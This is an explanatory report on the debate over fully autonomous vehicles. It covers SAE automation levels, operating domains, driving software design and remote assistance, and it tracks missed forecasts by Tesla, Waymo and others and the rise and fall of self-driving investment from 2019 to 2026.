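# The debate over whether fully autonomous vehicles are feasible, and the fall in investment after its 2021 peak

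## What "fully autonomous" means and how such a car drives

In everyday speech, a fully autonomous vehicle is one that drives itself with no person responsible for the driving. Engineers, carmakers and investors have argued for more than a decade about whether such vehicles are feasible, and still do now that the first ones are in service. By September 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless taxi service in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). But nobody has shown a car that can do without a driver on every road and in all weather. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about money, but much of it comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

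### Six levels, and who is responsible

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. That work covers the moment-to-moment tasks of steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and signaling, but not choosing the destination. The level also depends on whether the person or the machine has to respond when something breaks or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

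| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest and supervises | Cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system | Lane centering combined with that cruise control |
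| 3 | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request | A feature for slow freeway traffic jams |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and can stop safely without help | Nothing | A robotaxi (a car that passengers hail by app and that has no human driver) in one part of a city |
| 5 | The same, wherever a competent driver could manage | Nothing | A car that its owner could send to any airport to fetch the family; none exists |

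The most important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without needing correction, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, because the system can recognize only some of what happens on a road and somebody has to watch for the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says that "if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving while it is on. A Level 3 system still needs a person who can take over within several seconds of an alert. Levels 4 and 5 need no such person, so the passenger can sleep even if a computer fails. The system itself must then bring the car to a stable stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

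The levels record what the manufacturer set out to build, though people often read them as a score for how well a car drives. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a level. A prototype robotaxi with an employee at the wheel is therefore already Level 4 if the company is developing a Level 4 car. A Level 2 car stays at Level 2 however well it drives. A higher level is also not necessarily harder to build. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than the Level 4 airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades.

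Experts and companies disagree about whether steadily improving driver assistance, the everyday name for Level 2, can lead to full autonomy. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that route "a false summit". It argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because a supervising human handles situations that the system would otherwise have to face. Waymo has a stake in this dispute, since it competes with Tesla, whose robotaxis grew out of a driver-assistance product.

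The title of that Waymo post uses "fully autonomous" for miles that were all driven at Level 4. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because people use it to mean anything from Level 5 alone to every level. It also objects to calling a Level 4 service in one city center "full automation", a term it reserves for Level 5. Full autonomy therefore already exists as Waymo uses the term, but nobody has achieved what SAE calls full automation.

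This report calls Level 4 "driverless in set areas" and Level 5 "general autonomy". A car with general autonomy must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably handle. It may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road. A car that stays inside the United States for purely legal reasons can still qualify, and being unable to drive one particular road does not automatically disqualify it.

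### The operating domain

Every Level 4 system has an operating domain (formally, an operational design domain), the places, roads, weather and speeds in which its designers intend it to drive. The same software can therefore count as Level 4 on one street but not qualify for any level of automation on the next.

A Level 4 car can drive with nobody at the wheel, but it must not drive itself outside its operating domain. If the edge of Waymo's domain in San Diego runs between two streets a block apart, a Waymo car can drive itself on one but not the other, even if both have the same lane markings, speed limits and traffic. The car's sensors and software are also the same on both streets. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company expanded its coverage in October 2026 across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and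 the San Francisco Bay Area. If that expansion included the second street, the car became able to drive itself there without any change to the street.

A company may keep its cars off a street because the software cannot handle it, because the company has not finished checking that it can, or because it sees too few customers there. SAE International notes that a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, can reflect revenue and risk management as well as technical limits. The boundary of a service area shows where the company has accepted responsibility for the driving, but is only indirect evidence of what the software can do. A service map therefore doesn't show whether the software would fail outside the boundary, as skeptics may infer, or repeat its success there, as enthusiasts may assume. The domain also includes weather, so heavy snow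 can put a street out of bounds while the car is already on it.

### One left turn, step by step

Developers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of separate modules, each passing its result to the next. An unprotected left turn shows what the modules do. The car waits at a green light with no arrow and has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic. In Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, Nathaniel Fairfield, who led Waymo's driving behavior team, called such turns some of the trickiest maneuvers in driving, mainly because they depend on what other people will do.

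Before its cars drive in a new area, Waymo makes a detailed map of it (an "HD map") that includes lane markers, curbs and crosswalks. The software compares this map with live sensor data to locate the car precisely, even where satellite positioning drops out. At our intersection, the map shows where the oncoming lanes run and where the far crosswalk is. It can also help determine where to wait, since the best position for starting a turn differs between intersections (Waymo, 2021). The company's engineers treat the map as one of several inputs, which frees the onboard computer to focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

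The car's sensors can include lidar, cameras, and radar. Lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its echo. Light travels about 0.3 meters in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 400 nanoseconds has made a round trip of 120 meters, and the object is 60 meters away. Millions of pulses in all directions produce a three-dimensional picture, by day or night. Cameras capture what lidar misses, most importantly the color of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras.

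The perception module turns these measurements into a list of objects. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has said in text reprinted by Future Transport News that software handling this kind of turn has to estimate each object's category, size, shape and heading while everything moves. In our example, the list might contain a sedan 60 meters away, approaching at 30 miles an hour, and a pedestrian at the far curb.

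The prediction module uses that list to estimate what each road user might do next, usually as several possible paths. For example, the sedan may hold its speed or slow down, and the pedestrian may step into the crosswalk the car is about to cross.

The planning module then chooses a path and a speed. At 30 miles an hour, the sedan covers 60 meters in about four and a half seconds. If the turn takes five seconds, the car should wait, unless the sedan's driver is slowing to let it through. Judging whether the driver is doing so is the hard part. In dense traffic, a large enough gap may never open unless another driver makes room. The car then has to edge forward without committing to the turn, which Fairfield described as a polite request, and the planner revises its choice as other drivers respond.

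Control, the last module, converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects small errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer of onboard software that checks the main system's proposed paths before they reach the control module. A second computer runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the first one fails.

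### When the car needs a person

Suppose the gap opens, but a construction crew has closed the street beyond and the map does not show it. If the software cannot determine how to proceed, the system can stop and send a request to remote assistance staff, who answer a question or suggest a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff respond to requests from the car rather than monitoring it continuously, and the driving system can use or reject their advice.

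SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time. It does not count remote driving as automation. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that, as an exception to Waymo's usual practice, a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

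A car that needs remote help may not always qualify as Level 4. Philip Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that such a car could be said to drop to Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies in 2026, found that remote staff raise doubts about "the true level of autonomy" in the industry.

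Koopman's reading is hard to square with the wording of the standard. A Level 2 driver has to supervise constantly and step in unprompted, and a remote assistant does neither. Level 4 depends on what the vehicle does if no remote assistant responds. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's truck would carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. But one of SAE's examples of remote assistance gives Koopman some support. A car stops in front of an object, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed. SAE counts recognizing objects as part of the driving task, so the assistant briefly does part of the driving. How much this matters depends largely on how often it happens.

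### Training one network to do the whole job

End-to-end learning replaces the separate modules for perception, prediction and planning with one neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Engineers train this network to turn sensor data directly into driving. In the simplest version, they feed it recordings of human driving, and a training algorithm adjusts the values until the network's output is close to what the drivers did. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies taking this approach.

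One such system is EMMA, a research model from Waymo. A slide by Vincent Vanhoucke shows that it takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "turn left", and outputs a path. Ordinary control software can then follow the path, though some other systems produce the steering commands directly. In the earlier left turn, no module would list the sedan at 60 meters, and no line of code would calculate the gap of four and a half seconds. If the network has learned something equivalent, it is spread across its internal values, where an engineer cannot simply look it up.

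An end-to-end network avoids the loss of information that occurs when one module passes its results to another. An entry reading "pedestrian, far curb" omits that she is looking at her phone, unless someone included a field for it. A network trained as a whole can learn to use any detail in the image that helps, but its mistakes are much harder to diagnose. If a modular car turns into too small a gap, engineers can check whether the speed estimate or the prediction was wrong. Waymo calls the difficulty of doing this with a single network the black-box problem, and told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo says it has tried the same tools, but it competes with the companies that use this method.

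The parts of Waymo's current system exchange learned internal values and train together, as in an end-to-end system, but they also produce explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) helps with the long tail, the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but the car should still turn around or take another route. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that this design strongly resembles those Tesla and Wayve describe. The companies differ less over whether to use large trained networks than over how much to supplement them with lidar, detailed maps and independent checks.

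### Three things "feasible" can mean

Someone who calls autonomous cars feasible may mean that a car can operate without a human driver in set areas. Existing services are enough to establish that. People can still reasonably argue about how safe these services are and how far their areas can grow.

The speaker may instead mean general autonomy. In that case, adding another city to the list is weak evidence, unless it brings conditions that the earlier ones lacked, such as regular snow. It is also unclear what would settle the matter, because no test can certify Level 5. If the set areas grow large enough, hardly anyone may notice the difference in the taxi business, but a blind person in a remote village would be more likely to notice it. SAE International makes the related point that only a Level 5 vehicle could give someone who cannot drive all the mobility that an ordinary car gives someone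 who can.

Finally, "feasible" may mean profitable, whether in set areas or everywhere. Profit depends on what the vehicles, maps and remote staff cost per ride and on what passengers will pay, so a company could build cars that drive well and still lose money. An investor could therefore have pulled out in 2022 without doubting that the cars could drive themselves.

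## The dates promised since 2012 and why they kept moving

By 2022, investors had been hearing target dates for driverless cars for a decade. Most of those dates passed without the promised car, though a few forecasts look more accurate in their original wording than in later retellings. These are some of the best-known forecasts from companies other than Tesla.

| Who and when | What they promised | Due | Outcome |
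|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, September 2012 | "Ordinary people" would experience self-driving cars within a number of years you could count on one hand | 2017 | Partly met: from April 2017 some Phoenix-area residents got rides, with an employee at the wheel |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need the license he could get in four and a half years | Late 2019 | Missed: public driverless rides began in October 2020, in some Phoenix suburbs |
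| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume" Level 4 car without steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Missed: Ford never launched it |
| John Zimmer, Lyft co-founder, September 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | Missed: Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed: its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022, in part of San Francisco |
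| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Missed |

Brin's forecast was the most accurate because he promised the least. He didn't say that the driver's seat would be empty or how many people would get a ride. Urmson described a goal his team was "committed" to, and they missed it by about a year, if reaching a Phoenix suburb counts as meeting it. GM launched a paid driverless service two and a half years late and never reached the scale it had announced.

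Even Waymo, the most successful company, fell far short on scale. It had about 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. US robotaxis in total gave a little over 450,000 rides a week, or about 64,000 a day, according to McKinsey's *Where to next?*. Brooks also keeps a list of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. His standard is strict, since he does not count a car that relies on remote staff as what the executives promised.

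### Elon Musk's forecasts

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast self-driving so often that one can treat his statements as a data series. For each forecast selected below, the gap runs from the month he spoke to the end of the period he named. "Unsupervised" is Tesla's word for driving with no person in the car responsible for watching the road, and the Cybercab is its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel.

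| Said | Forecast | Latest date | Gap | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Cars drive 90% of miles themselves | Sep 2016 | 3 years | Missed |
| Oct 2014 | You can fall asleep in the car and wake up at your destination | 2023 | 9 years | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | Dec 2017 | 2 years | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | Dec 2017 | 14 months | Missed |
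| Apr 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | Dec 2020 | 20 months | Missed |
| Jul 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 | Dec 2020 | 5 months | Missed |
| Jan 2021 | A car more reliable than a human driver | Dec 2021 | 11 months | Missed |
| Jul 2023 | Full self-driving, "maybe what you would call four or five" | Dec 2023 | 5 months | Missed |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | Dec 2025 | 14 months | Missed, by a few weeks in Texas |
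| Jan 2025 | A paid unsupervised service in Austin | Jun 2025 | 5 months | Partly met: it opened on time, with an employee in each car who could stop it |
| Jun 2025 | A new car drives itself from the factory to its buyer | Jun 2025 | Days | Met |
| Jul 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | Dec 2025 | 5 months | Missed |
| Jan 2026 | Cybercab production starts | Apr 2026 | 3 months | Met, at a slow rate |
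| Jan 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US, including dozens of major cities | Dec 2026 | 11 months | Far short: eight cities |
| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving "everywhere on Earth" | Dec 2027 | 12 months | Open |

With one exception, the promised dates were three years away or less when they were announced. Until 2017 Musk often spoke of two or three years, but since 2019 his target has nearly always been the end of the current year or the next. Over the 13 years and 3 months between September 2013 and December 2026, the target moved back by 11 years and 3 months, so it came only two years closer. The comparison is rough, because driving 90% of miles autonomously is a much smaller claim than doing so on every road on Earth.

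The exception, a prediction from October 2014, was more accurate than most. By 2023 a passenger could sleep through a driverless ride in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, but Tesla did not offer such rides.

Musk also got some things right that the table leaves out. In October 2014 he expected Teslas to handle most highway driving the next year, and Tesla released its Autopilot system for highways in October 2015. In August 2022 he wanted self-driving in wide release in the US by the end of the year. That November Tesla opened a test version to everyone in North America who had bought its "Full Self-Driving" package, although the driver still had to supervise it. The forecasts that came true were mostly about product releases or single events that Tesla could schedule, while those about cars driving reliably with nobody watching failed.

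Of these forecasts, the one from October 2024 came closest. Tesla's safety statistics for its driverless service begin on 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's latest shareholder meeting. By the time of the meeting, the service covered eight cities, all in Texas and Florida.

At the same meeting, on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, points out that Musk was much more cautious minutes later, when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab. Musk also said that day that it would be dangerous to let everyone recover stuck cars remotely, and that "we have to be careful about the expansion". The news agency dpa-AFX, in *Musk* (2026),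 reported the forecast as being about what the cars will be able to do by the end of 2027. On that reading, it could come true even if no further country permitted driverless Teslas, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

### The cautious forecasters

Some people gave much later dates, or none. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. He expected automated driving in restricted settings much sooner. The 2075 date can't be tested yet, but he was right that automated driving would come to restricted settings first.

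John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told a conference in Lisbon in 2017 that fully self-driving cars were "here". In November 2018 he said that autonomy "always will have some constraints". The two remarks are consistent if both refer to Level 4, but listeners in 2017 understandably thought he meant cars that could drive themselves anywhere.

Brooks's predictions are a better test because he published them with dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. These are his entries on driverless cars, plus one on electric cars, as they stand in December 2026.

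| Event | Brooks's date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | Holds |
| A lane where such cars communicate and drive close together at high speed | Not before 2024 | Holds: he found no plans for the infrastructure |
| Robotaxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Disputable: Waymo opened in Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
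| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive | Not before 2025 | Holds: Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, without the dual use |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Likely to hold |
| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major city | Not before 2023 | Arguably too cautious: Nuro's driverless vehicles brought pizza to some Houston customers in 2021 |
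| A profitable garage, free of people, where cars park themselves | Not before 2023 | Holds: no clear earlier case |
| Robotaxis with free choice of pickup and drop-off, in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Too cautious by about eight years |
| Robotaxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | Not before 2035 | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | The first date holds; the second looks too optimistic |
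| Most US cities do this in most of their downtown | Not before 2045 | Open |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Holds: under 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks's forecasts have a good record, but their format makes it look better than it is. A "no earlier than" forecast cannot fail if the event never happens, so someone who had given 2100 as the date for every event would have done nearly as well. Brooks's dates were informative mainly because so many executives were predicting earlier ones.

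Brooks's clearest miss is his prediction about robotaxis that let riders choose where they are picked up and dropped off. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", but objected that remote staff help the cars and that Waymo often drops him away from his door. The drop-off objection has some force, but the one about remote staff is hard to maintain. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agrees to count services with remote operators toward the fifty cities in another prediction, and he should apply the same rule here.

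That update also declares the fifty-city forecast correct 18 months early, but Waymo has since expanded faster than Brooks assumed. He expected it to have ten cities at the end of 2026 and to need five times as many a year later. Compton counted 14 at the start of September, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted 16 metropolitan areas two weeks later. These counts are imprecise, partly because Waymo admits riders gradually. Compton included San Diego and Tampa, but Waymo's *From the road* (2026) says service there opened to everybody on 14 October. The counts may also understate progress on Brooks's test, since San Francisco and San Jose are both among the hundred biggest cities but Waymo serves them as one area. Waymo would still have to roughly triple its cities in 2027, which seems unlikely.

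Brooks was too dismissive of Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the Cybercab, its planned robotaxi without driver controls, was "years away from any realistic deployment". Ehsan reports that Cybercabs began rolling out in Austin that September, though the deployment is small.

### How surveyed experts moved their dates

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed leaders of the autonomous-driving industry about every two years since 2021. McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car?* says the 2023 answers implied delays of two or three years. Its *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that 58% of respondents in 2021 expected North America to be first with Level 4 driving on highways, while those in 2023 were evenly split between North America and China.

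In the 2025 survey the dates slipped by another one to two years on average.

| Milestone | 2023 answer | 2025 answer | Years away in 2023 | Years away in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 6 | 5 |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars (pilots) | 2030 | 2032 | 7 | 7 |
| Viable driverless trucks | 2031 | 2032 | 8 | 7 |

Experts surveyed in 2025 thought autonomous private cars were no closer than they had seemed in 2023. Over the same two years, the expected dates for robotaxis and trucks slipped by about one year. Respondents also came to expect less automation in private cars. In 2023, 52% expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher. By 2025 only 39% did, and the largest group expected an enhanced form of Level 2 to dominate in 2035.

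The survey respondents have their own interest in the industry, so their answers are not a neutral check on company forecasts. But the surveys show that many people besides a few publicity-seeking chief executives moved their predicted dates later.

### Demonstrations, definitions and regulators

Driving without a human has turned out to be much harder than most forecasters thought, mainly because of rare situations. This doesn't explain why experienced people kept underestimating the difficulty by so much, or at least kept talking as if they did.

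One plausible reason is that a successful demonstration makes most of the work look done. In 2010 Google's engineers completed ten routes of 100 miles each on public roads without a human taking over. Opening a driverless service to the public in a few suburbs took another ten years. Musk acknowledged in 2017 that working 99.9% of the time would not be enough, because nobody should fall asleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand, but in the same talk he predicted that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

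This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tesla also missed its dates for demonstrations. Musk promised the drive across the country by the end of 2017, repeated the promise in April 2017, and said in February 2018 that it would happen in three to six months, but Tesla did not meet either deadline.

Changing definitions can't fully explain the missed dates, since the cross-country drive kept the same meaning while its date moved. Other definitions did change. Brooks recalls that a "self-driving car" once meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere, but people now use the term for a taxi service without a driver on board. Musk's targets have included "feature complete" software, "basic functionality" and "unsupervised" driving. Such shifts make it easier to argue afterward about whether a forecast came true, but they did little to cause the delay, except perhaps by letting a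 company announce progress on an easier goal while the original one slipped.

Regulation is the reason Musk has offered most often. He made forecasts conditional on regulatory approval in 2019, 2020, 2022, 2025 and January 2026. Regulation can partly explain missed forecasts that covered many countries or cars without manual controls. GM asked the US government in January 2018 for permission to deploy a car without a steering wheel, and was still waiting when its 2019 deadline passed. But regulation doesn't explain why Tesla ran no driverless service in Texas until 2026, because the state has allowed cars to operate without a human driver since 2017. McKinsey's respondents also ranked regulation and liability as a medium problem in 2025, well below cost.

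### What a near date does for a company

A forecast can also be useful to a company before anyone knows whether it is true. Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente argue in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006) that statements about a technology's future attract money, staff and allies, and give separate organizations a common schedule. Once others have invested because of a promise, the people who made it face pressure to keep to it and rivals face pressure to match it, even if nobody has lied.

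The sociologist Jack Stilgoe has applied similar ideas to self-driving cars. He and Chris Tennant interviewed developers for *The attachments of "autonomous" vehicles* (2021), which argues that the word "autonomous" hides how much these cars depend on particular roads, rules and people. If the cars seem to need only better software, one that works in one city seems able to work in any city, and setting a date for all of them sounds reasonable.

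The circumstances of several forecasts fit this account. When Ford announced its 2021 date in 2016, it also announced investments in outside technology companies and a plan to double its Silicon Valley staff. Tesla charged car buyers in advance for self-driving software, and Brooks thinks many paid because of the prospect that their cars would soon work as taxis. Ehsan notes that expectations about autonomy support much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value.

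But the need for money cannot be the only source of optimism. Brooks had no robotaxi company to fund and a reputation for pessimism to maintain, yet he still judges his 2018 predictions to have been, overall, "a little too optimistic". For instance, he expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, but in mid-2026 the only place he could name that might have considered it was Singapore.

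Tesla's shareholders tried to hold Musk to his dates in court. They argued that he had misled them about self-driving while receiving, by their count, about $39.4 billion from selling stock (Stempel, 2024). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit on 30 September 2024 but allowed the shareholders to amend it. Many people remember the ruling as a finding that Musk's forecasts were "corporate puffery", meaning boasts too vague for an investor to rely on. Electrek described the judge as siding with Tesla's lawyers on that argument.

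According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm's newsletter that also covers the Tesla case, the judge applied "puffery" only to loose claims about safety and progress, such as that the cars were "superhuman". She treated the dates as forward-looking statements. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) also lists puffery and forward-looking statements as separate grounds. US securities law protects forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiffs cannot show that the speaker knew they were false. Anonymous witnesses for the shareholders said that Tesla's Autopilot department knew some of Musk's claims were "exaggerations", but the judge found their accounts too vague. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, took a similar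 view of investors' claims about Tesla's timelines. It held that at least four of eight challenged statements were clearly opinions and that the investors had not adequately alleged that any of the eight was false or misleading when made.

So the courts did not decide whether Musk believed his dates. The rulings suggest that a chief executive who gives investors a near-term date with suitable warnings runs little legal risk if the company misses it.

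Tesla buyers have got further in a separate suit. Claims Journal (2024) reported that a judge let some of their claims proceed over statements from 2016, including the promised cross-country drive. The *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, then allowed buyers to sue as a group. According to the legal commentary *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), the court found it reasonable to infer that nearly everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software had read Tesla's own description of it.

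## How much money went in, left and came back, 2019 to 2026

Funding for self-driving companies peaked in 2021, more than halved in 2022 and nearly halved again in 2023. It recovered in 2024, slumped in 2025 and reached a record in the first months of 2026. Waymo received most of the money in both 2024 and early 2026.

F-Prime, a venture capital firm that invests in robotics, has a consistent series of investment figures going back to 2019. Its *State of Robotics* gives the figures up to 2023, and *State of Robotics 2021-2025* continues them. They cover companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel that are building cars, trucks or delivery vehicles for public roads. The table shows Waymo's funding rounds separately because they are large enough to hide changes in the other companies' funding.

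| Year | All companies ($ billion) | Waymo | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 2020 | 8.2 | At least 2.25 | At most 5.95 |
| 2021 | 9.7 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 2022 | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 2023 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The 2020 row is imprecise because Waymo (2020) described its $2.25 billion as an initial close, so more investors could still join. The 2021 figure comes from Waymo's *Transforming mobility with the confidence of world-class investors* (2021). F-Prime seems to count Waymo's rounds in full, including whatever Alphabet contributed. The largest sum in its ranking of companies by money raised from 2021 to 2025 is $8.1 billion, the exact total of Waymo's two rounds in that period.

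### The fall after 2021

Funding fell to 58% below the peak in 2022 and 77% below in 2023, when the first decline ended. It reached a new low in 2025, at 87% below the peak. F-Prime attributes the weak 2025 to companies spending money they had already raised. Elsewhere, the same report puts the 2025 total at $0.9 billion instead of $1.3 billion without explaining the difference, but both figures are below the 2023 total.

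Funding for other robotics companies barely changed in 2022, when self-driving companies lost more than half of theirs. Subtracting vehicles from F-Prime's totals for the same regions leaves $8.4 billion for other robotics companies in 2021 and $8.3 billion in 2022. Their funding fell to about $5.2 billion in 2023, in what F-Prime describes as a correction across the whole venture market.

Carmakers and investors lost interest in passenger cars most of all. Passenger vehicles received 78% of self-driving investment over the five years to 2023, but in 2023, 80% went to trucking. Robotaxi, private-car and delivery companies across three regions of the world shared the remaining $0.4 billion or slightly more that year, the year after Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI.

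### Why the totals disagree

Two other counts are widely circulated. One comes from Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, whose latest figures appear in Tech & Business' *Autonomous Vehicle Funding More Than Triples to Record $21.4 Billion in 2026* (2026). The other comes from S&P Global Market Intelligence, whose data Vidal and Gupta (2026) analyzed. For 2025, the highest of the three totals is nearly eight times the lowest.

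| Count | What it covers | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 | 2026 without Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | Road vehicles in the Americas, Europe and Israel | 1.3 | Lists only Waymo's 16 | – |
| Crunchbase | Startups, including a maker of military drones | 5.9 | 21.4 by mid-April | 5.4 |
| S&P Global | Private equity deals worldwide, including suppliers and boats | 10.18 | 23.26 by 28 April | 7.26 |

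Much of the gap comes from how each firm defines a vehicle, and both count companies that don't work on self-driving cars. Crunchbase's three largest recipients in early 2026 were Waymo, Wayve and Shield AI, which makes military drones and the software that flies them. The second-largest deal in S&P Global's data was $1.75 billion for Saronic Technologies, which makes unmanned boats.

S&P Global counts firms that sell components, software and services for autonomous driving, while F-Prime puts lidar makers and other sensor companies in a separate category. F-Prime's series also leaves out Asia. China alone accounted for 18 of the 54 deals that S&P Global recorded in the first four months of 2026. The largest of them was a $500 million round for the software company Beijing Chusudu Technology.

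The sources also treat corporate money differently. F-Prime includes investments by corporations and buyout funds, which made up 24% and 31%, respectively, of its self-driving total from 2019 to 2023, so more than half of the "venture" money was not venture capital in the usual sense. S&P Global presents its figures as private equity investment and discusses companies such as Uber separately. F-Prime's broad definition of investors should raise its totals, so it cannot explain why they are the lowest.

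The counts agree much better on when investment rose and fell than on the amounts. Crunchbase counted $12.7 billion for 2021, according to a June 2024 article on CryptoRank, and $5.9 billion for 2023, a fall of 54%. It then counted $12.1 billion for 2024 and $5.9 billion again for 2025. Years are best compared within one series because the series cover different things. S&P Global's $23.26 billion for early 2026 includes boats, suppliers and Chinese companies, which F-Prime's $2.2 billion for 2023 does not, so the roughly tenfold difference between them doesn't measure growth in investment.

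### How much of the recovery was Waymo

Investment showed little sign of recovering in early 2024. Self-driving startups raised less than $800 million in the first four months of the year, by Crunchbase's count, before a handful of large deals brought in nearly $2.7 billion in May and June. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October.

Waymo accounted for about 90% of the recovery in investment in 2024, according to both F-Prime's and Crunchbase's figures. F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2025) reports that Waymo raised $5.6 billion that year, while all other companies raised $2.8 billion, up from $2.2 billion in 2023. Subtracting Waymo's funding from Crunchbase's 2024 total leaves $6.5 billion, up from $5.9 billion in 2023.

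In February 2026, Waymo announced another $16 billion in funding, about 15 months after the October 2024 round that an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF had told Fortune (2024) would probably carry it "all the way to a public listing". The new round valued the company at $126 billion, nearly three times its 2024 valuation of $45 billion. The $16 billion equals the total F-Prime recorded for the whole sector from 2021 through 2023. It made up three quarters of Crunchbase's 2026 total as of mid-April, and 69% of S&P Global's as of the end of that month.

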